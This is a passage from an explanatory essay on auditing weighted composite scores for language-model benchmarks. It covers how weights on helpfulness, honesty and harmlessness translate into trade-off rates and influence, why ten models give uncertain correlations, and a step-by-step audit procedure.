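Standardising the scores helps, but honesty then has the highest squared correlation, 0.711, because it is correlated with helpfulness and its smaller spread no longer reduces its influence. The value for harmlessness is still much lower.

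The developers could go further and solve for weights that give all three criteria the same correlation with the composite. A solution exists with all weights positive, and each criterion then has a squared correlation of 0.346 with the composite. On the original scores, the weights are 0.175 for helpfulness, 0.065 for honesty and 0.760 for harmlessness.

#### What the new weights cost

One point of harmlessness now offsets a loss of 0.760/0.175 = 4.3 points of helpfulness, compared with one point before. Honesty has so little influence that a gain of less than one point of harmlessness offsets a loss of ten points of honesty.

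Suppose model A scores 80 for helpfulness, 70 for honesty and 90 for harmlessness, and model B scores 72, 70 and 93. A wins by 80.0 to 78.3 under equal weights, but B wins by 87.8 to 87.0 under the new weights. The developers only tried to make the three criteria equally influential among ten particular models, and they haven't changed their minds about what a good model is. Yet the new weights value three points of harmlessness more than eight points of helpfulness, while equal weights did the opposite.

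The new weights also magnify measurement error. If the harmlessness score is the percentage of safe answers to 500 test prompts, the difference between A's 90 and B's 93 has a standard error of about 1.8 points. This adds an error of 0.6 to the difference between their composites under equal weights, and 1.3 under the new weights, which is more than B's lead of 0.9. When all the models score about the same on a criterion, the remaining differences are often partly chance, and the new weights give such a criterion a weight of 0.760.

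Honesty keeps more weight when the target is equal covariance shares, because this measure doesn't attribute everything helpfulness contributes to honesty as well. The standardised weights are 0.33 for helpfulness, 0.26 for honesty and 0.40 for harmlessness, or 0.13, 0.21 and 0.65 on raw scores. One point of harmlessness still offsets almost five points of helpfulness, since harmlessness scores are so close together. Any method that gives a criterion with a spread of 3 the same influence as one with a spread of 12 will produce a similarly high trade-off rate.

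If the developers believe that a point on one criterion is worth a point on any other, they should keep equal weights and report that harmlessness didn't affect the ranking this time. If they think a model below some level of harmlessness shouldn't be recommended, a minimum harmlessness score is a much better way to express that than a weight of 0.760.

### Ten models are too few

With ten models, the correlations in the example would be rough estimates. If the measured correlation between two criteria is 0.3, the 95% interval (based on Fisher's transformation, for normally distributed scores) runs from about −0.41 to 0.78, so we couldn't tell whether the two criteria conflict.

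For the measured correlation of 0.6 between helpfulness and honesty, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. The back-solved weights depend heavily on where in this interval the true value lies. With the other correlations unchanged, the standardised weight for honesty would be:

| Correlation between helpfulness and honesty | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
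| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.89 | 1.02 | −0.61 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.70, honesty has zero weight in the composite. Above that, its weight is negative, so a model would lose points for being more honest. If the measured correlation is 0.60, the developers would need about 130 models to be reasonably sure that the true correlation is below 0.70, and few comparisons of language models include that many.

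Even 130 models might not be enough, because some models are related. Several of the 15 models in *HearsayBench* are from the same developer, and two versions of one model tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. They provide less information than two unrelated models, so the usual confidence interval is too narrow. The benchmark's correlation of 0.70 between harm and the composite comes from 11 models, and its interval is about 0.2 to 0.9 even before accounting for related models.

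Covariance shares are less prone to extreme weights, but they come from the same small sample and are no more certain.

### Comparing models and comparing answers

A developer may use the same formula to rank finished models and to pick the best of several answers to a prompt. Each criterion's influence usually differs between the two uses, even though the nominal weights are the same, because scores vary across models for different reasons than across answers.

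Differences between models' scores come largely from general ability and the amount of safety training. Each model's score is also an average over many prompts. If most of the prompts are ordinary requests, nearly every answer is harmless, and the models' harmlessness scores fall within a few points of each other.

Answers to one prompt often come from the same model and differ in what they include. Here are four invented answers to someone who asks how many painkillers are dangerous.

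| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 20 | 95 | 57.5 |
| Short warning and a helpline number | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Clear information with safety advice | 80 | 75 | 77.5 |
| Full details with no safety advice | 90 | 40 | 65 |

The correlation between the criteria is −0.85, and harmlessness has a covariance share of −0.18. For a question about a cake recipe, all four answers would probably get 100 for harmlessness, so harmlessness would have no influence. The same formula can therefore give harmlessness a negative influence on one prompt and none on another, whatever its influence on the ranking of models.

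The scoring rules also affect how much influence each criterion has. *Pragma-VL* instructs the judge to give a score of 0 for harmlessness to a simple refusal with no explanation. If the bare refusal above got 0 instead of 95, with the weights unchanged, the correlation between the two criteria would go from −0.85 to 0.47, and harmlessness would account for 58% of the variance.

*HearsayBench* has some evidence of the same difference. Models that give better advice mostly give safer advice too, but the four weakest models did better on harm than on capability. When Iranmanesh and colleagues read the answers, they found that these models often said less. A thin, generic answer is worse advice, but it may be safer because it avoids recommending anything dangerous.

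Pooling answers across prompts doesn't solve the problem, because some prompts are harder than others. GPT-6.1-Sol averages 3.22 on harm for situations caused by laws and policies and 2.72 for those caused by someone's power over the user. That gap of 0.50 is nearly as wide as the one between the best and worst of the 11 stronger models. An auditor who pooled the prompts would count it as influence on the ranking, even though it has nothing to do with which model is better.

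Composite scores are also noisier for individual answers than for model averages. When Iranmanesh and colleagues rescored some answers with a second judge, the two judges' composites for single answers had a correlation of 0.77, although both judges ranked the models in that subset in the same order. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the disagreement, but an audit of individual answers can't rely on averaging.

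Training methods such as GRPO use only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. A developer who tunes the weights on a table of finished models and then uses them in training rewards has tuned them on differences between models, which is the wrong variation for training.

### How to audit such a score

The following steps need only a table of sub-scores and a spreadsheet or a short script.

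1. **Decide what the score is for.** To audit a ranking of models, use one row per model, with scores averaged over the same prompts. To audit a choice between answers, calculate everything within each prompt first and then average the variances and covariances over prompts.
2. **Write down what the weights should mean.** If they are trade-off rates, state them in points and check them against a few pairs, such as models A and B above. If they are meant to produce a certain influence, state whether that is a share of the variance or a correlation with the total.
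3. **Put every criterion on a fixed scale where higher is better.** Use fixed end points, such as 0 and 100, and not the best and worst model in the table. Leave out rows with missing scores, or show them without a composite.
4. **Calculate the standard deviations and correlations.** Look for criteria on which almost every model is near the top of the scale. Their differences may be mostly chance.
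5. **Calculate each criterion's covariance share and its squared correlation with the composite.** With a few dozen models or fewer, straight lines are all the data can support.
6. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Draw the same number of models from the table at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the shares, and do this a thousand times. If there are several models from one family, draw whole families. The middle 95% of the results gives a rough interval, and with ten models it will be wide. Repeat the calculation without any model that seems extreme, such as one trained for a single criterion.
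7. **Test the ranking directly.** Drop each criterion in turn, then raise and lower each weight by a set amount, and count how many places the models move.

If a criterion has less influence than the developers wanted, they should first check whether the models really differ on it, because a larger weight mostly adds noise if they don't. If they do, the developers can raise the weight as long as they would defend the new trade-off rate. When other strengths shouldn't make up for a poor score on a criterion, the developers can set a minimum score for it or keep it out of the total, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did with harm.

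Developers should publish the sub-scores with the composite, because nobody else can repeat the audit without them. They should also publish the weights as trade-off rates, the standard deviations and correlations, the influence of each criterion with its interval, the models and prompts used to compute those figures, and any changes in rank from the last step. Most of this fits in one small table. For the constructed example, the note on harmlessness could read: "One point of harmlessness makes up for one point of helpfulness. Among these ten models, harmlessness had almost no effect on the ranking (covariance share −0.007), and the sample is too small to tell whether that would hold for other models."
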